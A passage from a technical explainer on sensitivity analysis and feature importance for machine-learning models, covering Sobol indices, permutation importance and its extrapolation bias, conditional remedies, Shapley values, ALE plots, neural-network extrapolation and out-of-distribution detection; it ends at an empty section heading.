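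Their second test used a network that checks the emblems on BMW cars, with 100 real photographs taken at different angles and light levels. Rotation had a share of 0.368, brightness 0.229 and their interaction 0.403. Bahr and colleagues conclude that the interaction had the greatest influence. However, its share was only 0.035 larger than rotation's, and the emulator's relative error was 0.23. The shares add up to 1 because they divide the emulator's variance, so they don't measure how much of the network's behaviour the emulator missed.

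Grouping pixels is another way to reduce the number of factors. In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) divided an image into an 11 by 11 grid and randomly faded each of the 121 cells towards a fixed value. With N = 32, this took 32 × 123 = 3,936 runs per image. The total indices mapped the regions that affected the classification, and comparing them with the first-order indices showed where regions acted together. In a picture of a lynx, for example, the ear tips mattered only if an eye was visible. The method uses the formulas of global analysis, but it describes the network's behaviour around one image.

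To evaluate the maps, Fel and colleagues blanked out pixels in order of importance and measured how quickly the network's confidence fell. On 2,000 images with the ResNet50V2 network, their method scored 0.121, where lower is better. RISE, an earlier method that also uses random masks, scored 0.127 with about twice as many runs, and blanking out one region at a time scored 0.350. With only 492 runs, their method scored 0.151, so sampling error made the maps noticeably worse, but they were still useful.

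The method's results on text depended heavily on the input distribution. To explain a language model's classification of film reviews, the method first removed about half the words in each run. It scored 0.662, worse than the 0.531 from removing one word at a time. Removing far fewer words in each run improved the score to 0.527. Another change gave each index a positive sign if removing that region or word lowered the prediction, and a negative sign if removing it raised the prediction. This improved the original text score to 0.598 but made the image scores worse.

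Sadeghi and Matwin compared six global methods on a small network that recognises handwritten digits with 99% accuracy. They used each method to rank the 784 pixels of an image, then measured how accurately the digits could be identified from smaller sets of pixels. Morris and the Sobol’ total index did best overall. Morris did best with the 84 highest-ranked pixels, although its accuracy was below 80%. The derivative-based measure and the total index from FAST gave inconsistent results. With 684 pixels, the methods performed almost equally.

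The comparison doesn't show which method is best for a given number of runs, because the sample sizes differed. Sadeghi and Matwin list 50 samples for Morris, 300 for Sobol’ and 1,000 for the derivative-based and delta measures. If 50 and 300 are the values of r and N in the formulas above, Morris took 39,250 runs and Sobol’ took 235,800. The comparison also used only one network and data set, so it is weak evidence about other tasks.

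### More than 10,000 inputs

Portone, Debusschere and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators*, calculated first-order indices for networks with up to 174,128 inputs. The inputs were the networks' weights, the numbers learned in training, rather than pixels. They were studying chips that store weights as electrical conductances, with small random errors. Storing a weight more precisely takes more energy, so an engineer needs to know which errors affect the output most.

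Their method needs no special matrices. It takes N random runs, sorts them into bins by the value of one input, and calculates the variance of the output within each bin. If the input matters, the output varies less within bins than overall:

S_i ≈ 1 − (average variance within bins) / Var(Y)

The average weights each bin by its share of the runs. The tester can sort the same N runs again for each of the other inputs, so the number of runs in the formula doesn't depend on k. Portone and colleagues also process the runs in batches to save memory. The method doesn't require control over the inputs, so it suits hardware with random errors. But it gives only first-order indices, and total indices would need far more data.

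The choice of bins can bias the result. In one test, bins of equal probability led to an underestimate of a sensitivity index even with 100,000 runs, because the output changed rapidly within the wide outer bins. Bins of equal width reduced this bias. Narrower bins also reduce it, but each contains fewer runs, which makes the estimate noisier.

Noise becomes a serious problem when there are thousands of small indices. Portone and colleagues tested a function with 1,000 inputs whose first-order indices add up to 0.35. With 1,000 runs, the positive estimates added up to 4.37. Negative estimates must come from error, so they kept only indices at least four times larger than the spread of the negative estimates. The retained indices added up to 0.18 with 1,000 runs and 0.29 with 100,000, so the filter also removed real effects.

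For a network that finds bright spots in satellite images, Portone and colleagues used 50,000 runs and kept 209 of 10,696 weights. The first-order indices of those weights added up to 0.96. A slightly lower threshold gave a total of 1.14, but true first-order indices of independent inputs cannot add up to more than 1. The ten largest indices added up to 0.52, and eight of them belonged to weights in the first layer. The team has not yet tested whether storing the selected weights more precisely would reduce the variation as predicted.

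Their larger network classifies small photographs. Errors in its weights reduced its accuracy from 88.9% to about 68% on average. After 750,000 runs, they kept 1,205 of the 174,128 weights, with indices that added up to 0.28. Of these, 768 were in a single layer and accounted for 0.24 of the 0.28. Portone and colleagues think substantial interactions are likely, which would explain the low sum. But even without interactions, the 172,923 discarded weights could account for the remaining 0.72 if their indices averaged about 0.000004, less than a tenth of the threshold.

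## What goes wrong when a test combines values that never occur together?

Many of the methods described so far change one input without regard to the others. If the inputs depend on one another, these methods produce implausible combinations, and a learned system's outputs for those combinations may have little basis in its training data. The problem is easiest to see in permutation importance, one of the most popular sensitivity measures in machine learning.

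### Shuffling one column

Permutation importance is the rise in a model's average error when a tester shuffles one input's values among the rows. For a trained model f and n rows of data with known outcomes y, the score of input j is:

PI_j = (1/n) · Σ L(y_r, f(row r with x_j shuffled)) − (1/n) · Σ L(y_r, f(row r))

L measures error, for example as the squared difference between outcome and prediction. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the method in 2001 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The method works with any model, takes only n extra runs per input and needs no retraining.

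Shuffling a column keeps all its values, so each value is still ordinary by itself, but it breaks the column's relationship with the other columns. Suppose a hospital has records of 500 men and 500 women, and 40 of the women are pregnant. Shuffling the pregnancy column assigns about 20 of the 40 positive entries to men. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) uses this example to argue against the method. In the lender's files, shuffling employment can give a 22-year-old 30 years of work. Partial dependence plots and the hybrid rows of the two-matrix scheme also create such combinations.

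A high score is also ambiguous. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, explain that a score near zero corresponds to an input independent of both the outcome and the other inputs. A high score can therefore come from a relationship with the outcome, the other inputs, or both.

### Ten inputs with known coefficients

Hooker and colleagues tested the method on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise:

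y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0·x6 + 0.5·x7 + 0.8·x8 + 1.2·x9 + 1.5·x10 + noise

Each input was uniform between 0 and 1, and all were independent except x1 and x2, whose correlation could be adjusted. For a linear model with the correct coefficients, an input's permutation importance depends only on the size of its coefficient, whatever the correlation. With squared error, the score here is the coefficient squared, divided by 6. x1 and x2 should therefore tie with x3, x4 and x5, and rank below x9 and x10.

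Hooker and colleagues found that, in random forests trained on these data, the scores of the correlated pair were too high, and the bias grew with the correlation. Neural networks behaved differently, but the researchers thought they had similar problems. An analyst who uses such scores to discard inputs may keep two near-copies of the same information and drop an input that contributes more.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, reran the test with a correlation of 0.9, 2,000 rows and 50 repeats. The pair's scores rose in the random forest, but in the linear model and the neural network they stayed close to what they were without the correlation. The network may have done well because it fitted so well. It explained about 99% of the variation in new data, as did the linear model, compared with 85% for the forest.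 A network that has learned an almost exactly linear function will also be almost linear where it had no data.

### Why the scores rise in a forest

Hooker and colleagues attribute the bias to extrapolation. If two inputs, x1 and x2, rise and fall together, no training row combines a high x1 with a low x2, so the prediction for that combination depends on how the learning method extrapolates.

A simplified forest shows how this can inflate a score. Suppose x1 and x2 are identical in the training data, so x1 + x2 always equals both 2·x1 and 2·x2. Half the trees split only on x1 and learn 2·x1, and the other half split only on x2 and learn 2·x2. If both inputs are 0.1 in some row and shuffling raises x1 to 0.9, the true sum rises from 0.2 to 1.0. A tree that splits on x1 sends the row to a branch where both inputs were high in every training row, and returns 1.8. A tree that splits on x2 still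 returns 0.2.

Breiman's original version scores each tree separately and then averages the scores. The first kind of tree has twice the correct slope, and because the error is squared, its score for x1 is 0.67, four times the correct 0.17. The second kind scores zero. The average is 0.33, which is double the correct score and higher than the 0.24 for x9, even though x9 has a larger coefficient.

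If the tester instead scores the forest's combined prediction, the errors in this example cancel, because the average of 1.8 and 0.2 is the correct 1.0. But a second bias can remain, because a tree chooses the split that most reduces its error at each step. A split on x1 captures the effect of both members of the pair, a combined slope of 2, so it reduces error more than a split on x10, whose slope is 1.5. The trees tend to split on the pair first, which leaves less data for learning the effects of the other inputs. The forest then underestimates those effects, and the pair rises in the ranking.

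### Two models that agree on all realistic data

Consider two models of an outcome that always equals x1:

f = x1

g = x1 + 10(x1 − x2)

If x1 = x2 in every real case, the term in brackets is always zero, so f and g make the same correct predictions. Shuffling x2 doesn't change f's predictions but makes g's very inaccurate. If the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, shuffling x2 raises the mean squared error of g by 100/6, or about 16.7, which is 200 times the variance of the outcome.

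Testing only on realistic data cannot show that g uses x2 and f does not. The two models have identical outputs on those data, so any score calculated from those outputs is the same for both.

The difference between f and g matters only if x1 and x2 can differ. Suppose they are readings from two thermometers in the same room. When both read 20 degrees, both models return 20. If the second thermometer sticks at 15, f still returns 20 but g returns 70. An engineer would want to know this before installing g, and only a test with "unrealistic" readings would show it. If x1 and x2 are instead the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, which the program itself converts to a common scale, they can't differ unless the program has a fault.

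Training can easily produce a mild version of g. Suppose the true outcome is x1, but the fitted model is 0.9·x1 + 0.1·x2. The errors in the two coefficients cancel when the inputs are equal, so the model's predictions are correct. Shuffling x2 breaks the cancellation and gives x2 a positive score, although x2 adds no predictive information beyond x1. Chamma, Engemann and Thirion derive this effect for linear models in general in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*. A larger test set does not remove the effect, because it comes from error in the trained coefficients.

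The score for x2 is a false alarm about the world, but correct about the model.

### The dispute over free and conditional changes

An analyst can change an input freely, without regard to the other inputs, or conditionally, by drawing the new value from those that occur alongside the other inputs' current values. Researchers have argued about this choice mostly for Shapley values, which divide a single prediction among the inputs. Calculating them requires the model's prediction when only some inputs are known, so the analyst has to average over the unknown ones, either freely or conditionally.

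Rescale x1 and x2 so that both average zero, and take a case in which both equal 1. The prediction is 1 under either model, and the Shapley values are:

| | f, free | f, conditional | g, free | g, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 0.5 | 11 | 0.5 |
| x2 | 0 | 0.5 | −10 | 0.5 |

The free values match how each function uses its inputs. The conditional values give x2 half the credit in f even though f doesn't contain x2, because knowing x2 is as informative as knowing x1.

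Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for changing an input without adjusting the others to match. They say that others had confused observing an input with intervening on it. A lender who learns that an applicant is 22 can infer that the applicant has probably not worked for long, but typing 22 into a program's age field changes no other input. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) restates the argument by saying that, if the goal is to explain the prediction algorithm, its inputs are formally distinct from the real-world quantities they represent. On this view, the analyst can ignore the real-world dependence between age and employment when setting the program's inputs.

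The other side, which includes Frye and co-authors, holds that only realistic inputs matter. Changing inputs freely can give an incorrect explanation when they are highly correlated, because the explanation rests partly on predictions for cases that never arise. The 11 and −10 in the table describe g correctly, but they would puzzle a user who will see only equal inputs and a prediction of 1.

The freedom that lets g differ from f is also a security concern, because a dishonest developer can choose how a model behaves on unrealistic inputs without changing any real decision. A biased model could then look harmless to an auditor who relies on artificial cases. Hooker and colleagues cite Slack and co-authors (2020), who showed that explanations built on such inputs can mislead.

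*Causal Shapley Values* proposes a third approach, which changes an input along with the other inputs it affects in the real world. In the loan model, an extra year of age lowers the predicted risk by 0.05 points if employment stays fixed. If each extra year of age also brings 0.8 years of employment on average, and each year of employment lowers the risk by 0.2 points, the total reduction is 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.21 points. The method can report the direct and indirect parts separately, but the analyst has to know which inputs cause which.

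*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice between free and conditional Shapley values depends on the question. For loan applicants who want to know why a model made its prediction, free values were more effective at showing how to change it. In another example, researchers wanted to find which genes were truly related to an outcome. They used the lasso, a linear method that sets many coefficients to zero and often keeps only one of several correlated inputs. Conditional values identified more of these genes because they shared the credit with inputs the lasso had dropped. Free values improved when the researchers switched to a model that spread its coefficients over correlated inputs.

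This position is more convincing because the two sides are largely answering different questions. Hooker and colleagues similarly distinguish their own aim, which is to use a trained model's importance scores to estimate the relationship that produced the data, from a "model audit", which takes the trained model as fixed and only summarises its behaviour. Their evidence of bias concerns the first purpose. In an audit, the forest's response to a high x1 and a low x2 is still a correct description of the forest, though it may not be very useful.

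Even people interested only in the data may need different measures for different questions. Debeer and Strobl imagine a company with two new screening tests for a disease, A and B. If doctors can use only one test, the company should choose the one more strongly related to the disease. If doctors already use an established test X and can add only one more, it should choose the one that adds the most information to X. Test A could be the better choice in the first case and the worse one in the second if it mostly duplicates X.

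### Shuffling only what the other inputs do not predict

Conditional permutation aims to keep the relationships between inputs. In the version by Chamma and colleagues, the tester takes these steps for each input j:

1. Train a second model to predict x_j from the other inputs.
2. Subtract each prediction from the actual value to get a residual.
3. Shuffle the residuals among the rows and add them back to the predictions.
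4. Run the original model on the new rows and measure how much its error rises.
5. Repeat the shuffle many times, and divide the average rise by its standard deviation to test whether it could be chance.

The method requires training one extra model per input. Chamma and colleagues use a random forest for each extra model, even when the original model is a large neural network, so each one takes little compute to train.

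The tests used artificial data with 300 rows and 100 inputs in ten correlated blocks, with 100 repetitions of each experiment. Only five inputs affected the outcome. As the correlation rose towards 0.8, ordinary permutation flagged too many irrelevant inputs as significant, while the conditional version kept the false alarm rate at the intended 5%. The two methods ranked the inputs almost equally well, so the main benefit of the conditional version in these tests was in deciding which inputs to call significant.

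Shuffling residuals can still produce impossible rows. Suppose the lender's second model predicts 3 years of employment for a 22-year-old who has 2, and 36 years for a 60-year-old who has 26. The residuals are −1 and −10. Swapping them gives the 60-year-old a plausible 35 years, but gives the 22-year-old −7 years. This happens because years of employment vary much more among older people, while shuffling treats the spread as equal at every age. Chamma and colleagues also describe an alternative that draws replacement values from rows in the same leaf of a forest, which avoids values that nobody has.

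Borgonovo and colleagues instead replace each value with its rank in the column, convert the ranks to a normal scale, shuffle the residuals on that scale and convert the results back. Since only ranks change, no value can leave its original range. They prove that the new rows follow the same distribution as the real ones if the converted inputs are jointly normal, an assumption called a Gaussian copula. But unless the correlation is perfect, a Gaussian copula gives every combination some probability, so it can make a 22-year-old with 30 years of employment rare but not impossible.

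Conditional scores are also easy to misread. If x1 always equals x2, neither can change while the other stays fixed, so both inputs score zero in f and in g. A reader who thinks the scores measure how much a model uses each input would conclude that f = x1 doesn't use x1.

### Refitting without the input

Another remedy is to remove the input, train a new model on the rest and compare its error with the original model's. The new model never has to predict for an artificial row. Variants keep the column but, before retraining, fill it with shuffled values or values drawn conditionally on the other inputs. Hooker and colleagues state that, with squared error, conditional changes and retraining all aim to estimate the same quantity, and in their simulations these methods did not show the bias that free shuffling produces. They regard drawing the values conditionally and then retraining as essentially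 the "gold standard".

The main drawback of refitting is that it requires a new training run for each input, which Chamma and colleagues consider impractical for large models. Refitting can also give odd results. Hooker and colleagues cite work showing that adding a column of shuffled values can substantially improve predictions when the real inputs predict the outcome only weakly, so an analyst could conclude that removing a useless column had done harm.

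Refitting also changes what the test measures. A lender that removes employment and retrains will learn whether other inputs can replace it, but the model it already uses may still depend heavily on employment. If two inputs are identical, removing either one and retraining does not hurt performance, and only removing both shows that the information matters. Shuffling the two columns together, keeping each pair of values intact, shows this with less computation. It gives a single score for the pair, which cannot be divided between the two inputs.

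### Accumulated local effects

An accumulated local effects (ALE) plot is an alternative to partial dependence. Instead of moving every row across the whole range of an input, the tester moves each row only a short distance. The tester divides the range of x_j into K intervals with edges z_0 to z_K. For each row in interval k, the tester predicts twice, with x_j set to the upper edge and then the lower edge, and takes the difference. Averaging the differences within each interval and adding up the averages gives the curve:

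ALE_j(z_m) = Σ (k = 1 to m) of [average over rows in interval k of f(x_j = z_k) − f(x_j = z_(k−1))]

This takes two runs per row for each input, or 2n in total, however many intervals the tester uses.

Partial dependence and accumulated local effects (ALE) plots differ when inputs are dependent and interact. If f = x1 · x2, and x1 = x2 with both spread evenly between 0 and 1, the partial dependence curve for x1 multiplies each value v by the average of x2, which gives v/2. At v = 0.9, that average pairs x1 = 0.9 with values of x2 near zero, a combination that never occurs in the data. The ALE curve uses only rows in which x1, and therefore x2, is near v. Its local slope is v, which accumulates to v²/2. The curve for x2 is the same, and the two add up to v², the model's prediction when both inputs equal v.

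ALE reduces extrapolation but doesn't eliminate it, since each short step still changes one input without adjusting the others. That is sometimes an advantage. For f = x1 and g = x1 + 10(x1 − x2), the ALE slopes for x1 are 1 and 11, so the plot distinguishes two models that conditional permutation cannot. But it does so using inputs where x1 and x2 differ slightly, which is unrealistic if x1 always equals x2. The curve also combines steps from different rows, so it doesn't predict how the model's output for one applicant would change over the whole range.

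Turning the plot into a single score is also difficult. Borgonovo and colleagues tried half the average squared difference between the edges, by analogy with the total index. For a linear effect with slope b and K equal intervals on a range of length 1, this is b²/(2K²), so doubling K divides the score by four even though the model and data haven't changed. In their test, these scores were far from the true values. A second index, based on squared slopes, avoided this problem but gave x1 and x2 the importance they would have had if they were independent.

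### Drawing inputs from a generator or an allowed region

A tester can also fit a generator, a model of how the inputs vary together, and draw new values from it. One example is a knockoff, an artificial copy of an input built to keep its relationships with the others. The tester replaces the original input with its knockoff and measures the rise in error. The generator can produce many new cases without retraining the model being tested, but it may be wrong. Chamma and colleagues warn that even small distortions in the knockoffs can lead to large errors. The generator also has the least data for rare combinations, where the tester needs it most.

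A tester who can state which combinations are possible can replace part of the generator with a rule. For example, an applicant's years of employment cannot exceed the years since they left school. The tester can then draw only inputs that satisfy the rule and calculate variance indices from them.

Take f = x1 + x2, with both inputs between 0 and 1 and the rule that x2 cannot exceed x1. The allowed region is a triangle. If all points in it are equally likely, the indices change as follows:

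| | Whole square | Triangle |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the output | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| First-order index of each input | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Total index of each input | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The rule makes the inputs dependent, which raises the first-order indices and lowers the total indices, as correlation did in the previous section. An input with a low total index may therefore still have a large effect on the function.

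The two-matrix scheme also needs changing. If the tester replaces x2 with a value from another valid row, one in six new rows breaks the rule. Discarding those rows would distort the estimate, so the tester must draw the new x2 from between 0 and the current x1. Borgonovo and colleagues give the general form of this calculation, which averages squared differences over conditional draws. The calculation is simple with one known rule, but real inputs usually have relationships that a short list of rules can't describe. A triangle excludes the 22-year-old with 30 years of employment but doesn't show how common 5 years would be.

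### How well the remedies work

Borgonovo and colleagues tested two of the remedies on the ten-input example. The first was conditional permutation on the normal scale, and the second used knockoffs on the same scale. They compared the estimates with scores calculated from the true function:

| Input | Coefficient | Score with free changes | Score with conditional changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.033 |
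| x3, x4 and x5 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.176 |
| x7 | 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.044 |
| x10 | 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.395 |

Inputs that are independent of the other inputs should have the same score in both columns. Their listed conditional scores are about 5% higher, so these reference values probably contain some error.

Both remedies came close to the conditional scores for the linear model and the neural network, but their results varied more for the random forest. This is a success only if the conditional scores are the right standard. Hooker and colleagues instead used the coefficients as their standard, by which the linear model's score of 0.167 for x1 was already correct. By the conditional standard, that score is five times too high, and x1 should rank below x7, even though x7's coefficient is half as large. The test also favoured the remedies, because the data came from a Gaussian copula, which both methods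 assume.

Their test on real data shows more clearly that free shuffling can fail badly. They used the Boston Housing data, which gives 13 inputs and the typical home value, in thousands of dollars, for each of 506 areas. A linear regression that also multiplied pairs of inputs explained about 92% of the variation in the test cases. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots raised the mean squared error by about 220, and shuffling the crime rate raised it by about 95. Both increases exceed the variance of home values, which was 84. With conditional permutation, these scores fell to 0.72 and 0.65, and property tax and access to main roads became the most important inputs.

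Shapley values computed by changing inputs freely were no more reliable. For one area with a value of $8,800 and a prediction of $6,000, the method assigned property tax a share of $448,000. The calculation had included artificial cases with predictions as low as minus $1 million.

In these data, free shuffling affected the random forest least, the reverse of the result in the ten-input test. This is probably because a forest predicts averages of outcomes from its training data, so its predictions cannot fall outside the range of those outcomes. A regression that multiplies inputs has no such limit, and an implausible pair of values can produce a very large product. A plain linear model does not multiply inputs, and it did well in the first test. No type of model is safe in general, because the size of the error depends on the function the model learned and on how far shuffling moves the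 inputs.

The remedies also disagreed with each other. For the zoning input, the knockoff score was 54, 75 times the score from conditional permutation. In the neural network, the free score for access to main roads was about 300% higher than with conditional permutation and 200% higher than with knockoffs. Borgonovo and colleagues nevertheless describe the effect of extrapolation on the network as low overall. They developed both remedies. The true scores are unknown for real data, so they can't be used to check which remedy is closer.

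In one check that doesn't require such a score, they plot the distribution of the model's predictions before and after shuffling. In the housing regression, free shuffling produced a long tail of extreme predictions, and conditional permutation removed most of it. The check takes little extra computation because the tester already has the predictions. It works less well for forests, because their predictions for implausible combinations stay within the normal range.

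## What do learned systems do with values beyond their training data?

In the housing test, the random forest's predictions stayed within the normal range, while the regression's did not. Models also differ in this way when a single input goes far beyond the training data.

### A straight line from 0 to 10

Suppose five models learn y = 2x from examples with x between 0 and 10, and all of them fit well. A tester then enters x = 100, where the true answer is 200.

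| Model | Output at x = 100 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 200 | It has one slope everywhere |
| Decision tree | About 20 | x = 100 follows the same branches as x = 10 |
| ReLU network | 20 + 90 × its last slope | It continues in a straight line |
| Tanh network | A constant that depends on training | Each unit levels off for large inputs |
| Radial basis function (RBF) network | 0 | Each unit responds only near its own centre |

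The tree returns the average outcome of the training cases in its last group, so the exact figure may be 19 or 20. Forests and boosted trees also stay constant beyond the range of the training data because they average or add up the outputs of individual trees.

Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, each of which returns a weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. The network's output is therefore made of straight pieces with a limited number of bends, and it continues in a straight line after the last bend. For example, if a network is trained on y = 2x up to x = 10 and is correct at x = 10, its prediction at x = 100 depends on the slope of the last piece. If that slope is exactly 2, the network returns the correct 200. If it is 1.9, the network returns 191, although the same slope error changes the prediction by only 0.1 between x = 9 and x = 10.

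Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the straight line begins soon after the training data end. They proved this for very wide two-layer networks under idealised training, along any straight path outwards from the origin. In experiments with other depths and widths, straight lines explained over 99% of the variation in predictions outside the data. A ReLU network that learned y = x² on the same range would continue beyond it with a slope of about 20, returning about 1,900 at x = 100 instead of 10,000.

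A network can extrapolate wrongly even when the true relationship is linear. Xu and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with enough data learns a linear function everywhere if the training data cover all directions from the origin. Inputs from 0 to 10 cover only one of the two directions on a line. If the true function is 2x, the function 2 · max(0, x) fits those data perfectly and correctly gives 200 at x = 100, but it gives 0 instead of −20 at x = −10. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, errors were much larger when the training data left out some directions.

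### Growing confidence and drift towards a constant

A classifier produces a score for each class and converts the scores to probabilities. With two classes, the probability of the first is 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ is the first class's score minus the second's. Far out along a ray in input space, a ReLU network's scores change linearly with distance, so Δ normally keeps growing in size. If Δ is 0.2 times the distance, the probability is 55% at distance 1, 88% at distance 10 and 99.995% at distance 50.

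*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 100% in almost every direction as inputs move away from the training data, unless two classes have scores with identical slopes. The paper also proves that in RBF networks, every score fades to zero far from the data, so the classes end up about equally probable.

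*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) seems to contradict the result for ReLU networks. The researchers found that predictions for unfamiliar inputs often drift towards the best constant guess, the single answer that would minimise the training error if the network ignored its input. This is the average outcome in the training data with squared error, and the share of each class in that data for a classifier. The researchers used eight data sets, with changes such as adding noise to photographs or replacing them with sketches. The more easily a small separate model could distinguish the new inputs from the training data, the closer the predictions came to the constant.

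They attribute the drift to the network's inner layers. Unfamiliar images match the patterns in the weights poorly, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer and the network's built-in constants dominate the output. These constants tend to produce an output close to the best single guess the network could make without seeing the image.

Both results can hold for the same network because they concern different changes to the input. Kang and colleagues changed the content of inputs whose size stayed limited, and their theory assumes inputs of length at most 1. Hein and colleagues considered inputs of unlimited size. In a ReLU network without built-in constants, multiplying the input by 50 multiplies every score by 50. An unfamiliar image with a Δ of 0.2 gets 55% confidence, while the same image with all its values multiplied by 50 gets 99.995%.

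Pixel values have a maximum, so an image file doesn't allow the multiplication, and Hein and colleagues say that their theorem does not directly apply to images. A column of incomes or sensor readings may have no maximum. Growing confidence is therefore a greater concern with tables, while testers can expect predictions on images to drift somewhat towards a constant. Kang and colleagues found exceptions to this drift, including adversarial inputs (inputs that someone has altered to cause errors), and they cannot yet predict when the drift will occur.

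### What counts as out of range

For a table with a few columns, a tester can check whether a new input lies outside the training data by comparing each value with its column's minimum and maximum. Three common alternatives are to check whether the input lies within the convex hull of the training cases (the set of all their weighted averages), to measure density (how many training cases lie around the input), and to measure the distance to the nearest training case.

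| Check | Flags a 22-year-old with 30 years of employment? | Flags a 45-year-old if the data cover only people under 30 or over 60? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum | No | No | Ignores combinations and gaps |
| Convex hull | Yes | No | Flags nearly everything when there are many inputs |
| Density | Yes | Yes | Hard to estimate with many inputs |
| Nearest case | Yes, with a suitable limit | Yes, with a suitable limit | Depends on units and on single odd cases |

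The hull excludes the 22-year-old because nobody in the lender's files started work as a small child, so no weighted average of their records gives such an early starting age. But it includes the 45-year-old, who lies between the two age groups. Distance handles both cases if the tester scales the inputs sensibly. Without scaling, a debt ratio of 1.5 is only 0.9 from the largest ratio in the data, a smaller distance than one year of age.

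The convex hull of the training data stops being useful when there are many inputs. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem about points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull unless the number of training points exceeds about 2^(d/2)/d, which is about 11 trillion for d = 100. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives the intuition that nearly all the volume in high dimensions lies near the boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball, 99.4% of the volume is in the outer 5% of the radius, since 0.95^100 is about 0.006.

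Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real images. They took the 512 numbers that a trained network computes from each image, picked some of those numbers at random, and checked how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images:

| Data set | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
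| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Networks classify such test images well, so Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside the hull does not indicate poor performance. This is a good argument against using the hull as a measure, but it doesn't show that distance from the data is harmless. An ordinary new photograph and a screen of random noise are both outside the hull, so a yes-or-no test can't distinguish them. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also reports that all test images fall outside the hull, but describes the extrapolation as limited.

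Checking minimums and maximums has a similar weakness. If a table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 independent columns of continuous values, each value in an ordinary new row has a 2 in 1,001 chance of setting a new minimum or maximum for its column, so the row has about an 86% chance of doing so in at least one column. For systems with many inputs, "out of range" means little unless the tester states how far out the input is and by what measure. For images, it again helps to measure properties of the whole picture instead of individual pixels.

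### Rare, erroneous and impossible values

The right response to an out-of-range value also depends on where the value came from. For example, a hospital system might estimate a patient's risk of death from measurements such as body temperature.

| Kind of value | Example | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Possible but rare | 42 °C in a patient with a severe fever | Answer if testing supports it there, and warn in any case |
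| Erroneous | 25 °C from a probe that has come loose | Warn and ask for a new measurement before answering |
| Impossible | −300 °C, which is below absolute zero | Abstain and report the fault |

Rare values are often the most important. *Short-term All-cause In-hospital Mortality Prediction by Machine Learning Using Numeric Laboratory Results* (Shimada, Nakabayashi and Komatsu, 2023) describes a critical value as a laboratory result so far from normal that it may indicate a life-threatening condition and requires immediate action. A system that only abstained on such values would give no alert when a doctor most needed one. If its risk estimate is unreliable for these values, it should still refer the case to a person.

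Software can sometimes recover the true value from an erroneous entry. If someone enters a body temperature of 98.6 in a Celsius field, the software can prompt them to confirm that they meant 98.6 °F, which is 37 °C. A reading of 25 °C is harder to interpret, because either a loose probe or severe hypothermia could produce it. It is safest to treat the reading as a possible emergency until someone checks.

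A fixed rule, which needs no training data, can reject impossible values before they reach the model. A distance or density check can't tell the three kinds of value apart, since all of them may be far from the training data. Telling them apart requires outside knowledge, such as physical limits, units or readings from a second sensor.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes a common approach, in which the system treats an input as unfamiliar if a confidence score falls below a threshold. Hein and colleagues' theorem shows that this can fail for ReLU networks, because inputs very far from the training data may receive the highest confidence. Rescaling the probabilities doesn't solve the problem.

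A separate density model does not fully solve the problem either. Hein and colleagues cite reports of such models assigning high density to inputs from outside the classes they were meant to describe. They instead trained classifiers to assign equal probability to every class on noise images, including ones altered to make the classifier as confident as possible. This training made the classifiers much less confident on noise and on unrelated images, while their error on the original task stayed about the same.

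Kang and colleagues used the drift towards a constant to make a system abstain. Their network predicted the reward for each action, which was +1 for choosing the correct class, −4 for choosing a wrong class and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, a random choice earns (1 − 9 × 4) / 10 = −3.5 on average. The best constant prediction is therefore −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so a network that drifts towards it will abstain.

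On four image data sets, the network abstained more often as the images became less familiar, and its lead in reward over a standard classifier grew. The standard classifier almost never abstained, but the comparison was partly unfair because its training never rewarded abstention. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, a classifier should answer only when it is more than 80% sure, since 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. A classifier that used such a threshold did even better than the network, but Kang and colleagues had calibrated it on the unfamiliar images, which a real user may not have. They also say that their own method is probably not the best available.

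A threshold that catches more unfamiliar inputs usually flags more ordinary ones too. Suppose a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of ordinary ones. If 10 of 10,010 inputs are unfamiliar, it will flag about 500 ordinary inputs and 9 or 10 unfamiliar ones, and staff may soon ignore its warnings.

### Mortality predictors and critical vital signs

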